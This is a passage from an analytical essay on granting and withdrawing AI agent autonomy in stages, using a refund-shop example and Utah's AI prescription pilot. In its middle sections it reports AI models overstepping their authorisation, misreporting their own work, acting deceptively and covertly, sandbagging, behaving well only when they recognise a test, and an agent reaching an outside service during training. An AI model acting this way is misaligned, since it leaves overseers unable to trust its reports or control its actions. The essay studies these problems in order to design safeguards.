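n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 100 requests per courier and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 requests carry about as much information as 275 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. To lower it, the shop should look for new couriers, products and kinds of complaint before it collects more requests like those it already has.

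### Average success and reliability

Suppose a shop has two refund systems, each right on 80% of requests. The first always fails on the same 20% and gets the rest right. The second has an 80% chance of being right on any request, and may answer the same request differently on another run. Once the shop knows which requests the first system fails on, it can give those to a clerk and automate the rest. The shop can't divide the second system's work this way, because that system might fail on any request.

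Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, call the first system more reliable. They divide reliability into four parts, with twelve measures in all, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Part | What the researchers measure | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, use the same kinds of steps in the same order, and cost about the same | The same claim gets the same answer on Monday and Tuesday |
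| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request | "It came broken" gets the same treatment as "it arrived damaged" |
| Predictability | Calibration, whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures, and a score that combines the two | The system is less sure about the claims it gets wrong |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | The system pays the right amount to the right customer |

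To measure how consistent results are, the researchers run each task several times, find the share of successes p̂, and average (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first refund system would score 1 and the second about 0.36. A buyer also needs to know a system's accuracy, because a system that failed every request would score 1.

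Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One set had 165 tasks that required web browsing, work with files and reasoning over several steps. The other simulated an airline's customer service desk, where agents issued refunds and changed bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions five ways, and made tools fail 20% of the time.

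Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on the web tasks. Models that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models recovered well from broken tools, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the request.

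Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but not always at predicting which tasks they would fail. A refund system that reports 80% confidence on every request and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't use its confidence to choose which requests the clerk should see. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence predicted failures no better than chance.

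The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were minor. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The overall reliability score leaves out safety so that good average behaviour can't hide a rare disaster. But 26 tasks are too few to show how often rare disasters happen. Even an agent that broke no rule on any of them could still fail seriously on up to about 11% of tasks of that kind, and running each task five times doesn't add new kinds of task. The study also used only one software setup for each set of tasks, and an older model, GPT-4o, to judge the violations.

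Rabanser and colleagues argue that, until models are perfect, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without a human check. One objection is that reliability will not need separate attention as models improve, since a model that is always right is also consistent. They accept this for perfect models but reply that current ones are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

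METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has found a similar gap with programming and research tasks. It measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it, then estimates the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. An organisation that needs its agent to succeed 99% of the time would have to choose still shorter tasks, and it could not work out how much shorter from the 50% figure.

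### What changes when the clerk stops checking

Even a large and varied supervised record comes from a time when someone was checking the agent's work. When the clerk stops checking, the errors she used to catch reach customers, and the agent bases later decisions on them. If the agent copies a wrong delivery date into a customer's file, a supervising clerk corrects it before the agent's next step. Without her, the date stays in the file, and a month later the agent uses it to refuse a warranty claim. The supervised record contains few examples of the agent working from its own mistakes, because the clerk kept correcting those mistakes.

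Customers also change their behavior. Suppose that 1% of claims are fraudulent and the system pays 30% of those, making three fraudulent payments per thousand claims. Then people learn what kind of claim it accepts and tell others. If fraud rises to 4% of claims and the system pays 60% of the fraudulent claims, it makes 24 fraudulent payments per thousand, eight times as many, even though the system itself has not changed. A person paying these claims might notice that the stories had started to sound alike, but the system may judge each claim on its own.

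The kinds of cases a system handles can also change. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. The Arizona Daily Star reported that federal data showed no Waymo incidents involving freeway construction in Phoenix, so the company acted before the problem appeared in its crash record there. Its millions of miles on city streets provided no evidence about how the cars would handle freeway construction.

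Waymo says its safety performance held up as the service expanded to airports and to Atlanta. Over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. This is good evidence that its record on common injuries carries over to a new city. The evidence on serious crashes is weaker, because human drivers would have had only about 1.2 over that distance, and an equally safe fleet would have about a 30% chance of having none.

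A software update can make part of the record unreliable, because the new version may fail where the old one succeeded. The shop can give the new version all 3,000 old requests and investigate any answers that change, but this tests only the situations in which those requests arose. Conditions might also change while the model stays the same, for example if the courier changes its date format. Most of the models in the study by Rabanser and colleagues coped well with changes of this kind, although the researchers say their tests covered only some of the changes that agents meet in use.

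### Agents that recognise a test

An agent can also behave differently because someone is watching it. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell tests from ordinary use, may behave well in tests and worse elsewhere.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI studied covert actions by AI, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a written set of principles against such behaviour before acting, then tested it in more than 180 situations unlike those in its training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

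But the model's written reasoning often showed that it recognised the situations as tests. Making it more aware of being tested reduced its covert actions, and making it less aware increased them. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising tests, in which case the rate in ordinary use would be higher than 0.4%.

Developers have since had to deal with this in their own safety tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February 2026, describes preliminary tests by Apollo Research. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour, but the model's output often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because, given these remarks, it thought it would learn little about the model's behaviour without substantial further experiments.

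Suppose an agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises supervision. If it recognises supervision in 90% of 3,000 cases, only the other 300 are evidence about how it behaves unsupervised, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it always recognises supervision, the record gives no upper bound. At the refund desk, the agent can easily tell that it is supervised, because it must wait for a clerk to press a button.

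A supervised track record is better evidence of what an agent is able to do than of what it will choose to do unsupervised. A system that misreads dates will misread them whether or not a clerk is watching, so the clerk's records still show how often it happens. The records are much weaker evidence that the agent won't exceed its instructions when nobody has to approve its actions. The agent might also take more care alone than the records suggest, if it proposed doubtful refunds because it expected the clerk to catch any mistakes.

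### Hidden tests and a look inside

The shop can recover some of the lost evidence by hiding which actions it checks. It could let the agent send small refunds without approval, then hold a random sample for inspection before the money leaves the bank. If the agent can't tell which refunds the shop will hold, it can't behave better on just those. Three thousand inspected refunds without a violation would then support the 0.1% bound again for small refunds sent without approval.

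But most refunds give an agent little opportunity to exceed its authority. If only ten of the 3,000 gave it a real opportunity, an agent that misused none of them might still misuse such opportunities up to about a quarter of the time. The shop could create more opportunities, for example by leaving a customer's bank details where the agent can reach them but doesn't need them. The more unusual the planted situation, though, the more easily the agent can recognise it as a test.

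Researchers can also look inside a model for patterns of activity that correspond to recognising a test. In 2025, Anthropic found such patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and suppressing some of them made the model misbehave more often in some tests. This method lets a developer estimate how a model would behave if it believed a situation was real, even if it never mentions a test in its written reasoning.

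The researchers may not have found every pattern involved, and suppressing one may disturb other parts of the model's behaviour. A shop that buys access to a commercial model usually can't look inside it, so it depends on the developer to run these tests and publish the results. Hidden tests and internal study partly restore the case for trusting an agent because of its past good conduct. That case is strongest when the two agree, and relying on it is safer when the agent's permissions limit the damage if both are wrong.

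### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. If a model oversteps its limits even when it might suspect it is being tested, it will probably do so in ordinary use too. The main exception is a model that breaks a rule because it thinks the situation is unreal and nobody will be harmed.

In September 2026 OpenAI used evidence of this kind to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, in ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex, to handle more complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to exceed its authorisation without checking back, behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety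 systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it described its work to the user.

The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", an AI's habit of stopping before the work is done. Jain said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. A measure of average success would have shown only the improvement. A refund agent with a tendency to push through obstacles might treat a missing approval as one of them.

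The inaccurate reports may matter more than the overstepping. If a shop stops approving each action, it relies on the agent's report to learn what happened. An agent that exceeds its authority and says so leaves a record someone can act on. If the report is wrong, the clerk reading it may count a violation as a success, which would improve the agent's track record when the agent should have lost its permission to act. The shop should therefore base the track record on logs from the bank and the courier, which are independent of the agent.

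In these remarks, Jain doesn't say how often the model overstepped, so outsiders can't judge how far below OpenAI's standard it fell. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure, having paused training and tool use for its most capable models a few days earlier after an agent in training reached an outside service. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that this agent ran on a different model, so the incident is not evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra. But it shows the limits of monitoring an agent instead of approving its actions. A monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

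## Granting autonomy in stages and withdrawing it

A shop can go from approving every refund to approving none in five stages, taking one kind of refund at a time. The system does a little more at each stage, and the shop can return that kind of refund to an earlier stage if something goes wrong.

| Stage | How it works | Evidence for moving on | Reasons for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The system decides live requests, but nobody sees or uses its answers | When the system and the clerks disagree, the courier's records support the system at least as often | The shop repairs the system or gives up |
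| Recommendation | A clerk sees the system's advice and decides | Clerks with the advice make fewer mistakes than clerks without it | Clerks follow wrong advice that they would have rejected on their own |
| Approval before action | The system prepares each payment and a clerk approves it | The system's proposals, logged before the clerk sees them, are wrong less often than the shop can tolerate | The system proposes payments outside its limits, or clerks approve planted errors |
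| Action with later review | The system pays, and a clerk checks every payment while the shop can still recall it | Errors stay rare when nobody approves payments first, and recalls work | Errors increase, or clerks fall behind |
| Sampled audit | The system pays, and clerks check a random sample | This is the last stage | The sample contains too many errors, or the system commits one serious breach |

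Testing on old requests is cheaper than a silent trial, but it can make the system look better than it is. A file from March may contain a courier's report that arrived two days after the clerk decided, so a system that reads the file later sees evidence the clerk didn't have. In a silent trial, the system and the clerk both work with what is available that day. But a system that would normally ask a customer for a photograph can't do so during the trial, so the shop doesn't learn how it would have handled the reply.

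Once clerks see the system's output, their decisions are no longer an independent check on it. The recommendation and approval stages are therefore mainly useful for testing whether the advice improves the clerks' decisions, and whether the system can send each payment only once, in the right amount and to the right account.

Reviewing payments afterwards takes a clerk as much work as approving them beforehand, but the shop gains faster service and its first evidence of how the system behaves when it doesn't have to wait for approval. Reviewing afterwards suits only payments that the shop can recall. Cryptocurrency payments should stay at the approval stage, or go out after a delay long enough for a clerk to look at them. Some kinds of refund may never move beyond the recommendation stage, and the shop need not treat that as a failure.

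The shop should set its pass mark before it sees any results, because a manager who has paid for the system will be tempted to accept a near miss. It should also choose a test that a good system is likely to pass. In the earlier $500 example, about 430 cases without an error would show with 95% confidence that the system is wrong less than 0.7% of the time, which is rare enough to do without the clerk. But a system that is wrong only 0.2% of the time has a 42% chance of passing that test. If the shop instead checks 900 cases and allows up to two errors, it gets the same confidence, and the good system's chance of passing rises to 73%.

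### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is trying a staged approach with decisions that matter more than refunds. In October 2025 the state agreed to let an AI system from the telehealth company Doctronic renew patients' existing prescriptions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically don't allow an AI to do this. But Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

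A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and answers questions about her condition, side effects, allergies and other medicines. The system also looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed. It then either renews the medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled drug. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

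When Doctronic applied, its main evidence was its own study comparing its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care cases. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study tested agreement with doctors, on a different task from prescription renewal. Urgent care deals mostly with new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on whether an old treatment still suits the patient.

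Press reports disagree about how the pilot's phases work. The signed text is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and it sets out this plan:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
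| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The agreement requires reviews for only 250 patients in total. It lists 192 drugs in nine classes, so a per-class rule would have required 2,250 reviews before the AI could act alone in every class. If each of the 250 patients had one prescription, doctors would review an average of 1.3 prescriptions per drug. If drugs that prevent blood clots made up 4% of renewals, phase one would include about ten patients taking them, and even ten correct decisions would be consistent with an error rate of up to about a quarter in that class.

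Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 10% of cases are checked in phase two, but the agreement requires checking all of them. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the article may reflect a later change. If the AI made the same mistake with 1% of patients, reviewing all 1,000 patients' renewals would put about ten of these mistakes in front of a doctor, compared with about one if only a tenth were reviewed.

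The agreement also sets no required level for its benchmarks, which include the share of requests the AI approves and how often doctors agree with it. Under the written terms, the AI moves to the next phase after a certain number of patients, however well or badly it has done. State officials have since said that it must first show "consistent safety", but have not defined this. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months, so either fewer than 250 patients had used it by then or the state was applying a stricter test than the written one. There is no deadline for the reviews in phase two either, so a patient could finish a 90-day supply before a slow review reached her case.

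### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. The table scales the results to 1,000 requests, although the actual sample was small.

| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed (91%) | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor accepted the renewal | 43 |
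| AI recommended renewal, and neither doctor accepted it | 22 |
| AI passed the case on, and the doctor agreed that it should (69%) | 193 |
| AI passed the case on, and the doctor thought it overcautious (31%) | 87 |

At least one of the two doctors accepted 97% of the renewals that the AI recommended. The second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this figure could not have been lower than the first doctor's 91%. For a fair comparison, second doctors would also have had to check the 655 renewals that the first had accepted. If they had questioned 9% of those, both doctors would have accepted only 83% of the recommended renewals.

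Fierce Healthcare attributes the questioned cases to expected disagreement between reviewers, which probably explains some of them. But the questioned cases were probably also more doubtful than average, because second doctors accepted only about two-thirds of them. If they had accepted these renewals as readily as first doctors accepted renewals in general, the combined figure would have been 99%. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the extra information that first doctors wanted included laboratory results. From phase two onwards, such renewals would go to the pharmacy before a doctor could ask for more information.

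The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they saw the AI's work before deciding, which tends to raise agreement with the AI. The state has begun an independent review, which will be more informative if its doctors decide some cases without seeing the AI's answer.

Doctronic's doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention that a hospital had told her to stop a medicine, the AI and the doctor might both approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. According to a 6 May memorandum by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), a full medical record may contain kidney tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and discharge notes, but Surescripts mainly shows which prescriptions a pharmacy filled. The office acknowledges that this missing information matters most for long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

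The memo nevertheless recommends only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement would shut many of them out. Doctors also often renew prescriptions from a queue without much individual review. Both are reasonable arguments for letting the pilot continue, but the second also means the doctors whose agreement counts as success may be working to a low standard.

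There is little evidence yet on how Doctronic's prescription renewals affect patients' health. About three months after launch, the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. A doctor had authorised every renewal up to then, so the safety record reflects the combined work of the AI and the doctor. Doctronic must report any harm from a renewal that it learns of, but a patient who goes to hospital with a bleed may never tell the company. To find such cases, Doctronic could contact every patient when their supply runs out, or the state could match renewals against hospital admissions.

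### Objections and changes

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after patients could use the system. It argued that renewing a prescription is a medical decision because someone has to check for side effects, new interactions and a dose that no longer works. Without that reassessment, it said, a patient may spend years on the wrong treatment.

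The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it could change or cancel the pilot if the system missed its safety benchmarks. Its main reason for continuing was that a doctor still reviewed every renewal. That answers the board's worry about phase one, but in phase two a doctor would review each renewal only after the AI had issued it, and in phase three doctors would not review most renewals. The state also invited the board to examine the pilot's data, and mentioned agreement with doctors and escalation rates as measures.

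The American College of Physicians (ACP) urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) feared that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The plan for phase three supports this concern. If the AI makes the same mistake with ten patients out of 1,000 in a month, a 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance.

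The state proposed tighter rules for some drugs. The May memo would remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, start with a 30-day supply and see a doctor after about 90 days. The AI could no longer renew short courses of steroids. These changes would withdraw some of the AI's autonomy, drug by drug, without ending the pilot. The memo also claims that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests, yet it would require tests for the blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure.

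The memo also objects to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company denies that it can be liable for malpractice and caps damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state wants the company to drop the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to AI renewals. A company that pays for its system's mistakes has its own reason to pull the system back when those mistakes increase.

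The law professor Michelle Mello warns of a slower problem, "scope creep". According to TechTarget's summary of Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), once people have accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it first faced. Doctronic has already discussed such changes. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases where it had been overcautious, and his colleague Matt Pavelle hopes to add medicines such as injectable diabetes drugs later.

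Tuning would be useful if the AI could tell unnecessary escalations from necessary ones. Suppose it learned to renew the 87 cases in every 1,000 that it had escalated unnecessarily, but also began to renew a tenth of the 193 that doctors thought it was right to escalate. About 19 patients per 1,000 who should have seen a doctor would then get a renewal instead. No rule in the agreement would send a retuned system back to phase one, so doctors might review one version's handling of 250 patients before a different version acted alone. The state has said that it welcomes overcaution in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it.

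The agreement took effect on 24 October 2025 and lasts 12 months. Doctronic may ask for one extension, to October 2027 at the latest, but must do so at least 30 days before the first period ends. Without an extension, the company loses its protection from enforcement on 24 October 2026 and has 30 days to report to the state on how the pilot went. The wider programme is growing, though this is not evidence that Doctronic's system has passed its test. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's, and reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on.

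### Autonomy that grows without a decision

Most people who give an AI agent more freedom do so without an agreement or phases to follow. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how Claude Code users gave the tool more freedom between late 2025 and early 2026, when it still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%.

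Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's instruction and its next stop. Anthropic attributes the difference to users moving from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in.

The figures fit that explanation but don't establish it. They are averages, so the users who turned off approvals may not be the ones who interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Interruptions also don't always mean that the user caught a mistake. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing information or corrected the agent, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they correct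 the agent in about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favourable interpretation of the same data, that users grant agents much more freedom without intervening much more.

The people with 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users. They must have averaged about five sessions a day, because Anthropic included only users who had joined since 19 September 2025. Programmers who had a bad experience and gave up never reached 750 sessions, so their departure may explain some of the apparent growth in trust.

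Human involvement was also lower on harder work. Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. A staged procedure would normally do the opposite and keep people most involved in the work the agent is most likely to get wrong. Anthropic notes that step-by-step approval becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Its own model estimated these figures and tended to count human involvement where there was none. Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which added some caution.

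Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow work without necessarily making it safer. The evidence on tired reviewers supports that conclusion, although Anthropic also benefits from it. But a tool could still grant some autonomy in stages. It could offer to skip approvals only for kinds of action the user has seen many times, never for deletions or payments, and ask again when the model changes.

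### Rules based on acceptance

GitLab, a company that makes software for programmers, has published rules under which a system must reach set acceptance rates before it gets more autonomy. The acceptance rate is the share of a system's proposals that people accept. It is easy to count, but it measures agreement after people have seen the system's answer, and it depends on the reviewer as much as on the system. Suppose a tenth of a system's proposals are bad. Its acceptance rate would be 90% with a reviewer who catches all the bad ones and 100% with a reviewer who approves everything. A threshold of 95% would therefore promote the system only with the second reviewer, who catches none of its mistakes.

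A team could still grant autonomy based on how often reviewers accept the system's proposals, but plant some bad proposals and count acceptances only from reviewers who reject most of them. It could also check how many accepted changes someone later had to undo.

GitLab's rules also require people to justify holding a system back. Whether this is sensible depends on how much is lost by reviewing needlessly and by removing review too soon. Suppose a shop knows that its system is wrong either 0.1% or 5% of the time, but not which. Its clerk catches 60% of errors, and costs are as given earlier. On a $500 refund, review wastes about $1.80 on average if the low rate is right, and letting the system act alone wastes about $12.90 if the high rate is right. The shop should therefore keep the clerk unless it thinks the chance that the high rate is right is less than about 12%. On a $10 refund, review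 costs more than it saves at either rate, so anyone who wants to keep it should have to explain why. Many programming mistakes are like the $10 refund, because tests expose them and a team can restore the earlier version, but deleting a customer's only copy of a database can't be undone.

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and setting. This would avoid the situation in Utah, where a company's own doctors supplied the first figures on its product. The third party would still need to be independent of developers, since a certifier that they choose and pay may compete for business by being lenient.

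A certificate would also be too broad to serve as a permission, because the right level for an agent may be observer for $20 refunds and operator for closing accounts. The certifier doesn't know how good a shop's clerks are or how quickly the shop can recall a payment, so the shop should treat the certified level as a maximum and decide how far below it to stay. If the developer changes the model or adds a tool, the certificate no longer describes the current agent.

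### Taking autonomy back

The shop should decide in advance what will send the system back to the approval stage, because the people who rely on it can always explain away a bad week. Suppose clerks audit 100 random refunds a week and the shop can tolerate an error rate of 0.7%. It could send the system back whenever a week's sample contains three or more errors. A system exactly at the tolerated rate would trigger this rule by chance about once in 30 weeks. If the error rate jumped to 5%, there would be an 88% chance of triggering the rule in the first week. If the rate rose only to 2%, the chance would be 32% a week, so the shop would take about three weeks on average to notice.

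Some events should move the system back to an earlier stage without counting errors first. One payment outside its limits, or one false report of what it did, casts doubt on every action that nobody has checked. So does a change in the work, such as a new courier or a wave of similar claims. The shop should also move the system back when its own checks lapse, for example if the clerks who do the audit are ill for a fortnight, because nobody would know if the system had got worse.

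Returning an AI to an earlier stage should take less evidence than advancing it did. If the shop waits for certainty about a real problem, mistakes keep reaching customers, whereas acting on a false alarm only adds a few days of unnecessary approvals. Utah's agreement with Doctronic lets either party end it at any time for any reason, and lets the state demand a plan if the company fails to meet its obligations. However, it sets no error rate that would automatically return the AI to the previous phase.

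A new version of the model is a reason to pause and repeat the silent trial. The old version can keep paying refunds while the new one silently decides the same requests. If the two disagree on 1% of 2,000 daily requests, the clerks have 20 cases a day to investigate. Where they agree, the old version's record on that kind of request still applies. But because the new version takes no actions during the trial, the comparison won't show whether it is more likely to exceed its authority. The shop should therefore start it at the approval stage, even if it is right in most of the disagreements. The shop's contract also needs to let it stay on the old version until the test is over, since there is no time to test if the vendor updates every customer overnight.

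Limits on money and access protect the shop until someone notices a fault. When staff review refunds after they are paid, a useful rule is to let the system pay no more than staff can check before the recall period ends. If five clerks can each check 150 payments a day, the system may pay 750 a day, and the rest wait for approval. The shop should enforce the limit at the bank rather than in the agent's instructions. It should also give the agent its own login, so that a manager can cancel it without going through the agent or locking out the staff.

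Permissions can also expire. If the system's authority to pay refunds lapses every six months unless someone renews it, the shop has to look at the evidence regularly, and if nobody does, refunds go back to human review. Utah's 12-month limit has this advantage. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep the permission, whereas GitLab's rules put it on those who want to withdraw it.

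To repair what the system did before it was stopped, the shop needs a record of each payment showing which version made it and what information it used. If the system misread one courier's date format, the shop can then find every request from that courier, recall wrong payments and contact customers whose valid claims were refused. It also has to trace later decisions that relied on the mistaken ones. A pharmacy can cancel the remaining refills of a wrong prescription but can't undo the doses a patient has already taken, which is a reason to begin with short supplies.

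Withdrawing autonomy is practical only if people can still do the job. Suppose ten clerks used to decide 200 requests each per day, and the shop kept two of them after the system took over. If the shop withdraws the system completely, the two clerks can decide only 400 of the day's 2,000 requests, and 8,000 requests will be waiting after a five-day week. A manager who knows this will hesitate to stop the system even when she has good evidence against it. The remaining clerks may also have lost some of their skill. The shop can keep withdrawal realistic by training other staff to help, deciding in advance which requests can wait, and running without the system for a day every few months. A practice day would also reveal any task that only the system can now do.

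Utah would find this harder than a shop would, because it is using the AI to make up for a lack of doctors. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of the state's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of their area. If thousands of patients come to depend on the AI and the state stops it, they will have to turn to those doctors, and some will run out of medicine while they wait. The state could reduce that risk by requiring Doctronic to keep enough doctors available to take over all its renewals for a month.

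## Reasons to keep a human decision even when the system is more accurate

Suppose a state's unemployment agency tests an AI system and finds that it refuses 10 of every 1,000 valid claims, while the agency's staff refuse 30. If the agency leaves the decisions to its staff, 20 more of every 1,000 people with valid claims lose money the state owes them. Anyone who wants to keep the human decision has to explain what benefit justifies that loss, and why the agency couldn't get the same benefit with fewer wrong refusals, for instance by letting the system decide and having a person hear appeals.

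### Who answers for a mistake

When an official wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant can demand an explanation and blame the official if it is a bad one. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can leave nobody who can fairly be held responsible. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the result if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. No manual can describe what a learning machine will do, because its behaviour also depends on what it encounters in use.

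One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody in the building told the lift to do this. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, and could have prevented it only by stopping the lift from learning, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

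The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considers an autonomous weapon that decides to bomb soldiers who have surrendered. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmer, who could not foresee the decision, or the officer who launched the weapon, who did not choose the target. Blaming the weapon would be pointless because nobody can punish it. Since someone must be able to answer for deaths in war, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons, and a lower error rate would not change this conclusion.

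The best reply is that somebody chose to use the machine. An agency whose tests show 10 wrongful refusals per 1,000 valid claims knows it will wrong about that many people, though not which ones. Matthias dismisses such statistics because a good average doesn't rule out any particular error, but the agency can owe compensation for an error it did not foresee. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some kinds of legal liability require only that a person helped to cause the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity. A legislature could make the agency or its supplier pay for every wrongful refusal without finding anyone at fault. Utah's regulators similarly want Doctronic to stop disclaiming liability for malpractice.

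This deals with compensation but not with blame. A claimant who gets her money back with interest has most of what she needed. The family of a prisoner killed by an autonomous weapon wants someone to stand trial, and a payment from the defence ministry doesn't give them that. Sparrow's argument is therefore much stronger for decisions to kill than for decisions about benefits or refunds.

### Control without approving every action

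The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people must keep such control, but nobody had worked out what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for it, adapted from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions.

They call one condition "tracking", which means that the system's behaviour has to change when the relevant facts or people's moral reasons change. They describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It classified its test pictures correctly but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A benefits system might similarly learn to refuse claims submitted at three in the morning, because more of those were fraudulent in the past. It could make fewer mistakes than the staff and still refuse an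 honest night-shift worker for a reason that no official would defend.

The other condition, "tracing", is that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who designed or operated the system and who understood what it could do and her own responsibility for its effects. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink before driving. Similarly, the head of the agency can answer for a refusal she never saw if she approved the system and knew its limits.

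Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Modern airliners have systems that steer them away from other aircraft. Pilots normally defer to these systems in a split-second emergency, but they may override them in some cases, such as when the other pilot is plainly doing so. People exercise control mostly beforehand, through the work of engineers and inspectors and through the pilot's own check that the system will let him do what he ought to do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers have a duty to make this check possible.

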